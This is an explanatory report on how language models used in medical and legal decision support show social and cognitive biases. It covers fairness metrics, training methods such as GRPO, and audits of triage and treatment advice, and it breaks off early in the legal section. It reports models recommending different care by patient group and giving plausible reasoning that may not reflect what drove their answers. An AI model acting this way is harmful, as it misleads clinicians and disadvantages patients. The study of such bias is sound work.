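# Bias in the reasoning of language models that support medical and legal decisions, and how to reduce it

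## What biased reasoning means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on a very large amount of human writing. Doctors, patients, lawyers and judges now use these models to think through cases. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's symptoms to get a list of likely causes, or a judge's clerk might enter two briefs to get a summary of the law. Decision support means any use in which a model's analysis or recommendation reaches someone who makes a medical or legal decision or is affected by one.

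Most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, tends to make answers more accurate on hard problems and gives the professional something to check. The reasoning is biased when the conclusion shifts in a consistent direction with a feature of the case that should make no difference, such as a patient's race, a defendant's wealth or the order in which the evidence appears. The UK Government's guidance document *LLM Bias* defines bias similarly, as the systematic favouring of some groups, perspectives or outcomes over others. The word "systematic" excludes the random variation that also occurs in models' answers.

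### How much doctors and judges use these tools

The most direct figures on medical use come from a single product, OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' medical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a *JAMA* study, published on 15 October 2026, of 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians sent 270 million queries over that period. About half the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to notice a biased answer.

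Surveys are broader but less precise. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 72% of doctors reported at least one use for AI in their practice. The headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that more than half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online professional network for doctors, said they used AI daily.

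Judges are more cautious. In late 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* and got answers from 112 (22.3%). More than 60% of those had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The main use was legal research (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%). Because the response rate was low, judges with strong feelings for or against AI may be over-represented. A few judges have been open about using AI for more than research. One federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. Posner also noted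 that the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for resolving disputes.

Lawyers and litigants use models too. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford finding from November 2026 that more than a third of that year's civil suits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use.

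In 2026, people typically use these models to answer treatment questions or do legal research, and much more rarely to reach a verdict on a whole case. But most bias tests use verdicts on vignettes, which are short written cases, because verdicts are easy to compare. A model could pass such a test and still summarise the literature in a way that steers a doctor towards one treatment for one kind of patient.

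### Two cases, from the facts to the recommendation

In an invented case, a 49-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after two hours of chest tightness, nausea and sweating. Her first electrocardiogram is normal. The triage nurse writes up the history and adds "anxious, recent divorce". The doctor pastes the note into a language model and asks what to do next.

The written reasoning might go like this. The symptoms fit a heart attack, a panic attack or acid reflux. A normal first electrocardiogram makes a heart attack less likely without ruling it out. The patient is fairly young, and the anxiety and recent stress point towards panic. The model therefore recommends reassurance, an antacid and a visit to the family doctor within the week. Another run on the same facts would stop at the electrocardiogram and recommend repeating the blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged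 heart muscle releases. The doctor sees only one of these versions, and each sentence in it is medically defensible.

Bias can enter this chain in several ways. The nurse may write "anxious" more readily about a woman than about a man with the same symptoms, so that the facts are slanted before the model receives them. The training text may link chest pain in women with anxiety more often than the medical facts warrant, which makes the model more likely to produce the third step when the note says "she". The word "anxious" may also steer the reasoning whatever the patient's sex, because it offers a ready explanation early on. The reader can also add bias. A tired doctor who already leans towards a diagnosis of panic will find the rationale persuasive, and may not think to ask for the test that the text leaves out.

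*Judge AI* (2026) takes experiments that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn ran on human judges and repeats them with a popular language model. In one experiment, based on a war crimes case, the researchers kept the legal question the same but made the defendant sympathetic in one version and unsympathetic in the other. Such an experiment has an advantage over studying published opinions, because nobody can rerun a real case with a different defendant. Published opinions are also an unrepresentative sample, since most disputes settle or end without one.

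A model's reasoning on such a case would normally state the rule of liability, compare the defendant's conduct with it, address the precedents, and recommend a conviction or an acquittal. Suppose the sympathetic defendant has expressed regret for the war. That regret is irrelevant to guilt, but it can still influence the reasoning wherever the law leaves room for judgement. The model might interpret the same ambiguous order as defensive in one version and aggressive in the other, or apply an awkward precedent to one defendant and find grounds to distinguish it for the other. A judge who read only one of the two analyses would find nothing wrong with it.

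In the human experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges slightly. It did not affect the model's decisions, which is why Posner called the model a "formalist". He also pointed out that a model can produce plausible legal arguments that did not determine its answer. The same difficulty applies to the medical case, where the doctor who reads "normal electrocardiogram, recent stress" cannot tell from the page whether the word "she" affected the model's answer.

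### Social bias, cognitive bias and inconsistency

These examples contain different faults, and it helps to keep them apart because they have different causes and respond to different remedies.

A model's answer shows social bias when it depends on a characteristic of the person that is irrelevant to the question, such as race, sex, religion, wealth or sexual orientation. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, taken from a set of questions that deliberately leave out the information needed to answer. One chain of reasoning uses a stereotype to name a culprit, while another concludes that the text does not contain enough information to identify one. Both are fluent, but the first goes wrong in a single step, where it infers a person's conduct from their group membership.

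A model shows a cognitive bias when its answer depends on how someone presents the case, even though the facts stay the same. For example, the answer may change when the note opens with "the senior cardiologist thinks this is panic", or when the defence evidence comes before the prosecution's. The term comes from the psychology of human judgement, which describes how people give too much weight to the first number they hear or to the opinion of someone important. A cue is any feature of a prompt that may sway the answer, either through presentation or through a person's identity. Some cues work in both ways, such as a note that calls the patient "a frequent visitor to this department", which gives the model information about her medical history, her social position and the writer's attitude to her.

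Inconsistency differs from bias because it favours no group on average. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a recommendation to test a patient on one run and a recommendation to send the patient home on another. This is still bad for a patient who gets the wrong recommendation. A careless tester can also mistake it for bias by changing the patient's name, getting a different answer and assuming that the name caused the change.

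Running a model many times and taking the majority answer reduces inconsistency, but it can make bias worse. Suppose a model recommends the troponin test in 60% of runs when the patient is a man and in 40% of runs when the same patient is a woman. A majority vote over several hundred runs would recommend the test almost always for the man and almost never for the woman, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to nearly 100. Hall and colleagues argue more generally that majority voting over many chains of reasoning may entrench disparities, since the samples can share the same bias.

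### When a difference between groups is not a bias

A medical model sometimes needs to treat patients differently because of their sex or ancestry. A 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain needs a pregnancy test before a CT scan, and a man of the same age does not. Sickle-cell disease is more common among people with African ancestry, so ancestry can reasonably affect how early a doctor considers it. Sex also affects how to interpret the troponin test in the example above. Many laboratories use a lower threshold for women than for men, so the same result can be abnormal for a woman and normal for a man.

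The same is true in law, where a feature can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another. A defendant's wealth should not affect a finding of guilt, but it may properly affect the size of a fine, because many legal systems require the court to consider what the person can pay.

This means that every test for bias depends on a prior judgement about what should matter. That judgement is easy for pregnancy tests but harder for the 49-year-old with chest pain. Heart disease is less common in women of that age than in men, so a somewhat lower estimate of her risk could be right. A recommendation to send her home without a second blood test would still be wrong, because men and women with a suspected heart attack both need repeat testing. Whether a tester finds bias here therefore depends on whether they ask the model to estimate her risk or to recommend what to do next.

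Differences in overall rates are harder still to interpret. Demographic parity, one of the measures listed in the UK Government guidance, requires that outcomes occur at the same rate in each group. A model that recommends heart tests for 30% of the men in a hospital and 20% of the women violates demographic parity, but the gap may only reflect how common heart disease is in each group. It may also reflect past under-testing of women, which would leave fewer recorded heart attacks among women and so make the lower rate look justified. Criminal records have the same problem, because data on reoffending count only the people the police caught, and the police search more thoroughly in some places than in others.

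A tester can mistake a relevant difference for a bias, or accept a bias because the data seem to support it. Developers who try to remove bias face a similar risk, known as over-correction, where the model reverses the bias or starts to ignore a relevant difference.

### Counting changed answers

The simplest way to look for bias is a counterfactual audit. The tester takes a case, changes one feature, holds the rest fixed and compares the answers. Write $x_i$ for the original version of case $i$, $x_i'$ for the altered version, and $f(x)$ for the model's answer. With $n$ cases the flip rate is the share in which the answer changes:

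$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a tester changes "he" to "she" in 200 chest-pain vignettes and the recommendation changes in 24, the flip rate is 12%. Some of these changes would occur anyway, so the flip rate is meaningful only when compared with the noise floor, the share of answers that change when the tester reruns the identical prompt.

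The flip rate also doesn't show the direction of the changes. Suppose that when the patient is changed from a man to a woman, the heart test is lost in 20 of the 24 cases and gained in 4. Women then have a net loss of 16 tests in 200 cases, or 8 percentage points. If the test were instead lost in 12 cases and gained in 12, the flip rate would still be 12%, but neither sex would be at a net disadvantage.

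A counterfactual audit is useful because the tester does not need to know the right answer. The tester can see that the verdict changed with the war-crimes defendant's charm without deciding whether the defendant is guilty. For the same reason, the audit can miss wrong answers. A model that recommends sending every patient home has a flip rate of zero, even if some of those patients need treatment.

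### Comparing error rates

Once the correct answer is known, a tester can compare the model's error rates across groups. This catches a kind of unfairness that changing a pronoun in a vignette may miss. For example, a model that learned to recognise skin cancer mostly from pictures of pale skin may be less accurate for dark-skinned patients, even if no stereotype is involved.

Let $Y=1$ if the patient has the condition and $Y=0$ if not. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ if the model flags the patient, and let $A$ be the patient's group, either $a$ or $b$. The true-positive rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, $P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1)$. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without it whom the model flags, $P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=0)$. An error-rate gap is a difference between groups in either rate.

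Equal opportunity requires the true-positive rate to be the same for both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,A=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,A=b)$$

Equalized odds is stricter. It requires equality for the sick and for the healthy, so the false-positive rates must match as well:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,A=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Predictive parity turns the question round. It starts from the people whom the model flagged and asks how many of them really had the condition:

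$$P(Y=1\mid \hat{Y}=1,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid \hat{Y}=1,A=b)$$

Equal opportunity compares how often the model detects illness among ill patients in different groups, which is what concerns a patient who is ill. A doctor looking at a flagged case is more concerned with how likely the flag is to be correct, which predictive parity compares across groups.

Here is an example with invented counts. A model screens 100 patients from each of two groups.

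| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 32 |
| Sick and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Sick and missed | 10 | 16 |
| Healthy and flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 40 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| True-positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 = 5.9% |
| Share of flags that are right | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |

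The model misses half of the sick people in group B but only a fifth of those in group A, so it fails equal opportunity by 30 percentage points and also fails equalized odds. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would not see this gap. Accuracy is equal in the two groups only because more people in group B are healthy and the model seldom flags healthy people. The model satisfies predictive parity, since four out of five flags are correct in both groups. But when a condition is more common in one group, as it is here, no imperfect model can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds, so someone has to choose between them.

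Which group is worse off depends on what a flag leads to. In the hospital, flagged patients get treatment, and group B is worse off because the model misses its sick members. If the same table described defendants, "sick" would mean that the person would reoffend, and "flagged" would mean that the model recommends detention before trial. Group A could then complain that the model recommends detaining 20% of its members who would not reoffend, against 5.9% in group B. This kind of complaint is behind the best-known dispute in the field, over COMPAS, a risk-scoring system that US courts have used. Hall and colleagues recount that COMPAS drew attention because it labelled African American defendants high-risk disproportionately often, even after allowing for prior offences.

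Medical research also often uses the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. It equals $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of sick people the model flagged, $FP$ the number of healthy people it flagged and $FN$ the number of sick people it missed. Group A scores $80/100=0.80$ and group B $32/52\approx0.62$, so in this example the F1 score shows the problem that accuracy hid. *EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to read medical images, reports the spread of F1 scores across groups along with the gap in predictive parity and the difference in false-positive rates.

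All of these rates become unreliable when a group is small. With 32 sick patients, a measured true-positive rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. The groups that people worry about most are often those with the fewest cases in the data.

### What training contributes

A model gets its habits in stages, and each stage can add a bias or remove one.

The longest stage is learning from text. The program reads a passage, predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) and adjusts its internal numbers so that the actual next word becomes more probable. Repeating this over a large part of everything people have written teaches the program grammar, medicine and law, as well as whatever patterns the text contains about people. According to the UK Government guidance, some groups and regions appear far more often than others in training text, and developers cannot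 filter out the resulting associations as they would random errors, because the associations are patterns. For example, if doctors in old case reports attributed women's chest pain to nerves, a program that predicts those reports well will do the same.

Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives scores known as rewards, and changes so as to earn higher ones. In the version that made chatbots usable, the scores go back to human ratings. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Since people cannot rate millions of answers, developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict their choices. A common method gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

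$$P(1\text{ beats }2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer leads by 2 points, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 88%. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Human ratings can discourage openly prejudiced answers, because raters mark them down, but they can also encourage a cognitive bias. A rater who likes to hear that the senior cardiologist is right will reward an answer that agrees with the cardiologist, and the reward model will learn that preference.

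Some questions need no rater because a program can check the answer. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This works best in mathematics and programming, but it also works in medicine when a data set records the diagnosis for each scan, and Dai and colleagues use this reward. Extending it to fairness is much harder, and Hall and colleagues observe that no such verified reward exists there. Part of the reason is that a single answer seldom shows whether it is biased. "Send her home" may be a sound judgement or a prejudiced one, and telling which requires seeing what the model would recommend for a man with the same symptoms, or how it treats many other patients.

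A reward model is the usual substitute where direct checking is impossible. An outcome reward model scores the whole answer, while a process reward model scores each step of the written reasoning. A process reward model could give a low score to the inference from "recent divorce" to "panic" even if the final recommendation happened to be right. Its scores are only as good as the examples used to train it to recognize unfair steps.

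### The arithmetic of GRPO

Much recent work on bias in training builds on a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The "group" is a batch of answers that the model produces to the same prompt, not a demographic group such as race or sex. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its batch, so developers don't have to train an additional model to estimate how good an answer to expect.

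If the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward for that prompt and $s$ the standard deviation. (In practice programmers add a tiny constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero.) Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting far from the starting model keep the process stable.

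Dai and colleagues mention five possible rewards for one chest X-ray: 0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.58. The differences from the mean are −0.38, 0.22, 0.12, 0.32 and −0.28; the squares of these average 0.0776, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of about 0.279. Dividing each difference by 0.279 produces the advantages:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
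| 1 | 0.2 | −1.36 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.79 |
| 3 | 0.7 | +0.43 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +1.15 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −1.01 |

Training pushes the model towards answer 4 most strongly and away from answer 1. When rewards are only 1 or 0, a rare correct answer gets a large push. If one answer in five is correct, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer has an advantage of +2 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.5.

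If all five answers are wrong, however, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that patient. The same happens when all five are right, but in that case it does no harm. Dai and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns nothing from the hard cases it always fails, and that in clinical data these cases disproportionately involve patients from under-represented groups. GRPO also weights all prompts equally, so a group that supplies one prompt in a hundred has roughly a hundredth of the influence on what the model learns.

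The advantage also applies to every word of an answer, including the reasoning. Suppose two of the five answers about the woman with chest pain reach the correct diagnosis, one from the blood test and the other from an assumption about divorced women. If the reward depends only on the final diagnosis, both answers have the same advantage, and training makes both lines of reasoning more likely.

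## The case that models repeat human disparities in medical advice

If training can teach a model to diagnose panic from an assumption about divorced women, it can also teach other habits from doctors' writing, and many researchers in medical AI think it has. Doctors write up their cases within health systems that treat some groups worse than others. On this view, a model trained on such text learns both the inequality and the medicine, and applies them to new patients in every hospital that installs it. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, add that colleagues can notice one doctor's bias because doctors differ from one another, whereas a model could repeat the same bias at every encounter, without the variation that would reveal it.

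An older kind of software has already repeated human disparities in medical care. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a paper on emergency care, cites an algorithm that affected millions of US patients. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The algorithm used health care costs as a stand-in for illness, so patients on whom the health system had spent less appeared healthier than they were.

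### Unequal care by human doctors

Human disparities are clearest in the treatment of pain, because no scan or blood test measures pain and the doctor has to interpret what the patient says and does. Young and Matthews review this research in their paper on pain. Meghani and colleagues pooled twenty years of US studies and found that racial and ethnic minority patients received less pain treatment than White patients, across settings and types of pain. Emergency doctors prescribed more opioids after quality-improvement campaigns in the late 1990s, but Pletcher and colleagues found that White patients remained more likely to get them.

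Hoffman and colleagues offered a partial explanation in 2016. Half of the White medical students and trainee doctors in their sample endorsed false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who endorsed these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower and recommended less accurate treatment.

The evidence on sex is less consistent. In one group of emergency patients with abdominal pain, men and women reported similar pain scores, but 45% of the women received an opioid compared with 56% of the men, and the women waited longer. Other studies describe doctors attributing women's pain to psychological causes, as in the invented case of the 49-year-old with chest tightness.

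Disparities also appear in triage, the first assessment in an emergency department, which determines how soon each patient sees a doctor. Young and Matthews cite a matched comparison in which African American patients received less urgent ratings than White patients and waited longer. If models repeat these disparities, we would expect them to underrate the pain and urgency of Black patients, and probably of women, and to offer them less treatment.

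### Early tests of chatbots

In 2023 Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medical misconceptions, five times each. Every model produced some debunked material, and the models gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question again. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention false claims about racial differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds in *Same child, different risk*.

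Zack and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write teaching cases, among other tasks, and it produced too many male patients for illnesses such as COVID-19 that affect the sexes about equally. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in a Chinese model, Baidu's Ernie. Of the hypertension patients it invented, 79.2% were male, compared with 42.4% in national data.

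Omiye's and Zack's results describe models that are now several generations old, but they still show that false beliefs and skewed patterns can pass from text into a model. Most later studies are counterfactual audits of the advice that models give about a patient.

### 1.7 million recommendations

The best-known audit of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), published by the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, they presented each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and kept the clinical details the same. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations.

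Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when there was no clinical reason to do so. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, cites a finding that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically warranted.

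The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as rich, and advised no further tests more often for patients described as poor. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that these differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, gives more detail on the size of these effects. The researchers used 500 invented cases, each with 23 labelled versions and an unlabelled control. They asked nine models four questions about each version: how urgent the case was, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The models gave 432,000 answers in total.

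For each question, the researchers calculated a bias score, which is the average absolute gap between the labelled groups and the control as a percentage of the answer scale.

| Question | Lowest score among the nine models | Highest score among the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Further tests | 0.3% (Gemma-2-9B) | 1.2% (Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2-72B) |
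| Admission | 1.0% (Gemma-2-27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5-mini) |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% (Gemma-2-9B) | 25.0% (Qwen-2-72B) |

On average, the labels had little effect on urgency, tests or admission, but in some models they had a large effect on mental health referral. In one case, a 45-year-old has lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended no mental health assessment for the control patient but recommended one when the note described the patient as gay, bisexual or transgender. Two physicians who reviewed such cases saw no clinical reason for the added assessment.

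### Other specialties

Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, found a similar effect in cases involving bowel complaints. They wrote 100 cases with the help of a language model, paired each with 33 patient descriptions, and collected 136,000 answers from ten models in June 2025. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for a homeless Black patient as for the control, 1.49 times as high for a low-income patient and 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman. An odds ratio of 1.63 would raise a 20% referral rate to about 29%.

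This pattern does not hold everywhere. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same design with 100 emergency cases of dizziness and found fewer mental health referrals for homeless patients and Black transgender patients than for the control. If the models had simply learned that these patients need psychiatric help, changing the complaint should not reverse the effect.

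In China, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k and Baichuan2-turbo on 19 published teaching cases, varying the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. In 11 of the 19 cases, these variations significantly changed where the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis. The models ranked that diagnosis higher for insured patients but otherwise favoured no group consistently.

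The three models' treatment advice more closely matched human disparities. They recommended pain medication more often for men. They also suggested sending patients to another hospital more often if the patients were poor, uninsured or from an ethnic minority, which the researchers interpret as a possible refusal to treat.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how models list possible diagnoses, a step doctors take before treatment. Clinicians wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial list. The researchers asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses, once for a man and once for a woman, with ten repeats. The final lists for the man and the woman differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for both DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 78% for GPT-4o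 mini.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of sex. The researchers compared men's lists with women's, but did not compare two sets of lists for the same man, which would have shown how much the lists differ by chance. The lists also differed more when the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are.

A simpler experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. When the case omitted the patient's sex and the models had to predict it, all four labeled every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry patient female. A model with that association might well be less likely to suggest a heart attack when the patient is a woman, although the experiment did not test this.

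Wang and colleagues tested the most recent models in a study of childhood obesity published in August 2026. They used seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, through the websites that parents would use. They described two ten-year-olds who differed in one characteristic, stated that all other conditions were equal, and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity. The models chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions, and most of them usually chose a Black or Hispanic child over a White one.

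Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so a model that names the Black child may be reporting an average correctly. The mistake is to apply that average to two children whose circumstances are supposed to be equal, and the question somewhat encourages this.

The comparison between urban and rural children is better evidence that training text matters. Western models tended to assign the higher risk to the rural child and Chinese models to the urban child, even though all the questions were in English. This fits the idea that models repeat the medical literature of the places where they were developed.

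### Emergency triage

Triage suits a counterfactual audit because the answer is a single number. Most US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. They kept the real complaints, vital signs and medications, changed the patient's gender, and added an invented first name to match.

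All five models had flip rates above the 5% threshold the researchers had set in advance, ranging from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Random variation cannot explain Gemini-3-Flash's 11.7% rate, because its noise floor was 0.4%.

For the claim that models repeat human disparities, the direction of the changes matters more than their frequency. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, which matches the human pattern. Gemini-3-Flash had a ratio of 1.34. Given how often its answers changed, it rated the woman less urgent in about 6.7% of pairs and the man in 5.0%, a net disadvantage for women of 1.7 percentage points. Nemotron changed its answer almost four times as often as Gemini-3-Flash, but its ratio was 0.92, which left men worse off by about 1.8 points. The other two models were close to even.

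DeepSeek's result also shows why a hospital should not rely on a single measure. The model's ratings predicted hospital admission almost equally well for men and women, so a hospital that checked them only against outcomes would have found little wrong. Only the paired comparison showed that the same patient would often wait longer if described as a woman.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source models on the records of children in emergency care. Adding stable housing to the record changed one model's rating in 18.8% of cases, and adding homelessness changed it in 18.2%. Nearly all the changes for stable housing went in the opposite direction from most of the changes for homelessness.

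A 2026 audit by Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* took account of patients' actual outcomes to examine whether a changed triage rating would have hurt anyone, which these triage figures do not measure. According to Young and Matthews' summary, a psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use each led models to change priorities in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance status did not.

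### When more care is a harm

Advocates of this view can cite a 2025 review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, which covered 24 earlier studies and found gender bias in 93.7% and racial bias in 90.9% of those that looked for each. But these percentages don't show the size or direction of the bias, and the argument is weakest on direction. Human triage staff gave Black patients less urgent ratings, whereas the models in the 2024 study by Omar and colleagues gave them slightly more urgent ratings and were more likely to recommend admitting them. Models that had simply copied unequal care would have done the opposite. In their 2026 tests of pain treatment, Young and Matthews also found no racial gap that survived statistical correction.

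Omar and colleagues reply that clinicians, like the models, flag LGBTQIA+ and homeless patients for mental health problems disproportionately often, sometimes regardless of the patients' psychological state. Depression is more common in these groups, but the researchers think the difference is too small to justify the models' extra mental health referrals.

Another explanation is that the models were over-correcting. In 40 cases where only the labelled patient got a mental health referral, the researchers asked GPT-4o to reconsider. In 30 of them, it had explicitly cited the patient's group, often arguing that such patients are vulnerable and that doctors tend to miss their needs. It withdrew 20 of those 30 recommendations. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but these resemble advice on treating minorities fairly more than an old prejudice.

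Whatever its cause, extra care can harm the person who receives it. An unnecessary invasive procedure can cause complications and has no benefit. An unnecessary admission takes time and costs money. Moving one patient up the queue in an emergency department also makes other patients wait longer.

Mental health referral does the most damage when it replaces an investigation of the physical complaint. Referring the woman with chest tightness for anxiety would only be unnecessary if she also got a second troponin test, but it could be fatal if it replaced the test. The audits do not show how often a model would replace a test with a referral. The gastroenterology study, for example, put each question to the model separately, so a referral could not replace an endoscopy.

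A referral also stays in the record. If it leads to a psychiatric diagnosis, the patient will have a psychiatric history at their next emergency visit, which is one of the features that Jarrett and colleagues linked to harmful changes in priority. An offer of extra care could therefore lead to worse care later, although nobody has yet followed patients to see whether it does.

The findings that best match human under-treatment concern income, sex and stigma. Models recommended fewer scans for poor patients and less pain medication for women, and DeepSeek gave women lower urgency ratings.

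### Invented cases and stated labels

Much of this evidence comes from invented cases. Language models wrote all 500 cases in the 2024 study by Omar and colleagues, and physicians reviewed only 200 of them. Language models also wrote the cases in the gastroenterology study, which physicians reviewed. The dizziness cases were also synthetic, and the obesity study asked about two children with hardly any medical history. The Chinese study and the one on differential diagnosis used cases prepared by experts. Both *EQUITRIAGE* and the audit by Jarrett and colleagues drew on real patients, as did half of the *Nature Medicine* cases, but in *EQUITRIAGE* and the *Nature Medicine* study the researchers added the names or labels.

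A label in a patient's note can itself distort a model's answer. Doctors seldom record sexual orientation when a patient has a strained back, so a model may assume it matters when it is mentioned. In the back-pain case, at least five models also added a mental health assessment when the note described the patient as heterosexual, which suggests they were responding partly to the mention of sexuality, whichever group it named. Income labels such as "high-income patient" are similarly rare in medical notes, where an address, occupation or insurer more often indicates wealth.

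Different cues for the same characteristic can also have different effects. When Young and Matthews changed only the stated gender, DeepSeek still rated women as less urgent 1.57 times as often as men. Gemini showed a gender preference only when the first name changed too, so an audit that used the gender label alone would have missed it.

The wording of clinical notes is a more realistic cue, because doctors write judgemental remarks in real records, often unintentionally. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how such stigmatising language affects advanced models. A single sentence shifted their decisions towards less aggressive treatment, and more such language had a larger effect. Here the models do reproduce the human pattern of under-treatment, and they can do so even when the notes don't state the patient's race, sex or income.

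## The case that models repeat human disparities in legal decisions

The legal version of this argument is that courts have treated some groups worse than others, and their judgments contain those unequal decisions. As with doctors' case reports, a model that learns to predict these judgments can learn the unfair patterns too. According to *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), it usually does so indirectly, by linking wording about a group to the outcomes its members received in unequal past rulings. On this view, a model inherits more of the courts' unfairness as it gets better at predicting their decisions.

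*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites several examples of unequal treatment by people. Judges may regard claimants without a lawyer as less competent and decide against them more often. Jiang and Kuang (2018) found that defendants in China with a rural household registration received harsher sentences than those with an urban one.

### What accurate prediction can hide

*The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a study of asylum decisions in which the share of successful claims varied greatly with the judge, the date and the location of the court. The researchers built a model that predicted the outcomes well, with an F1 score of 89.8%. The score rose to 93.8% when they kept only the decisions of six judges, three who granted asylum at high rates and three who rarely or never did. The study attributes this performance to the judges' habits, not to legal reasoning.

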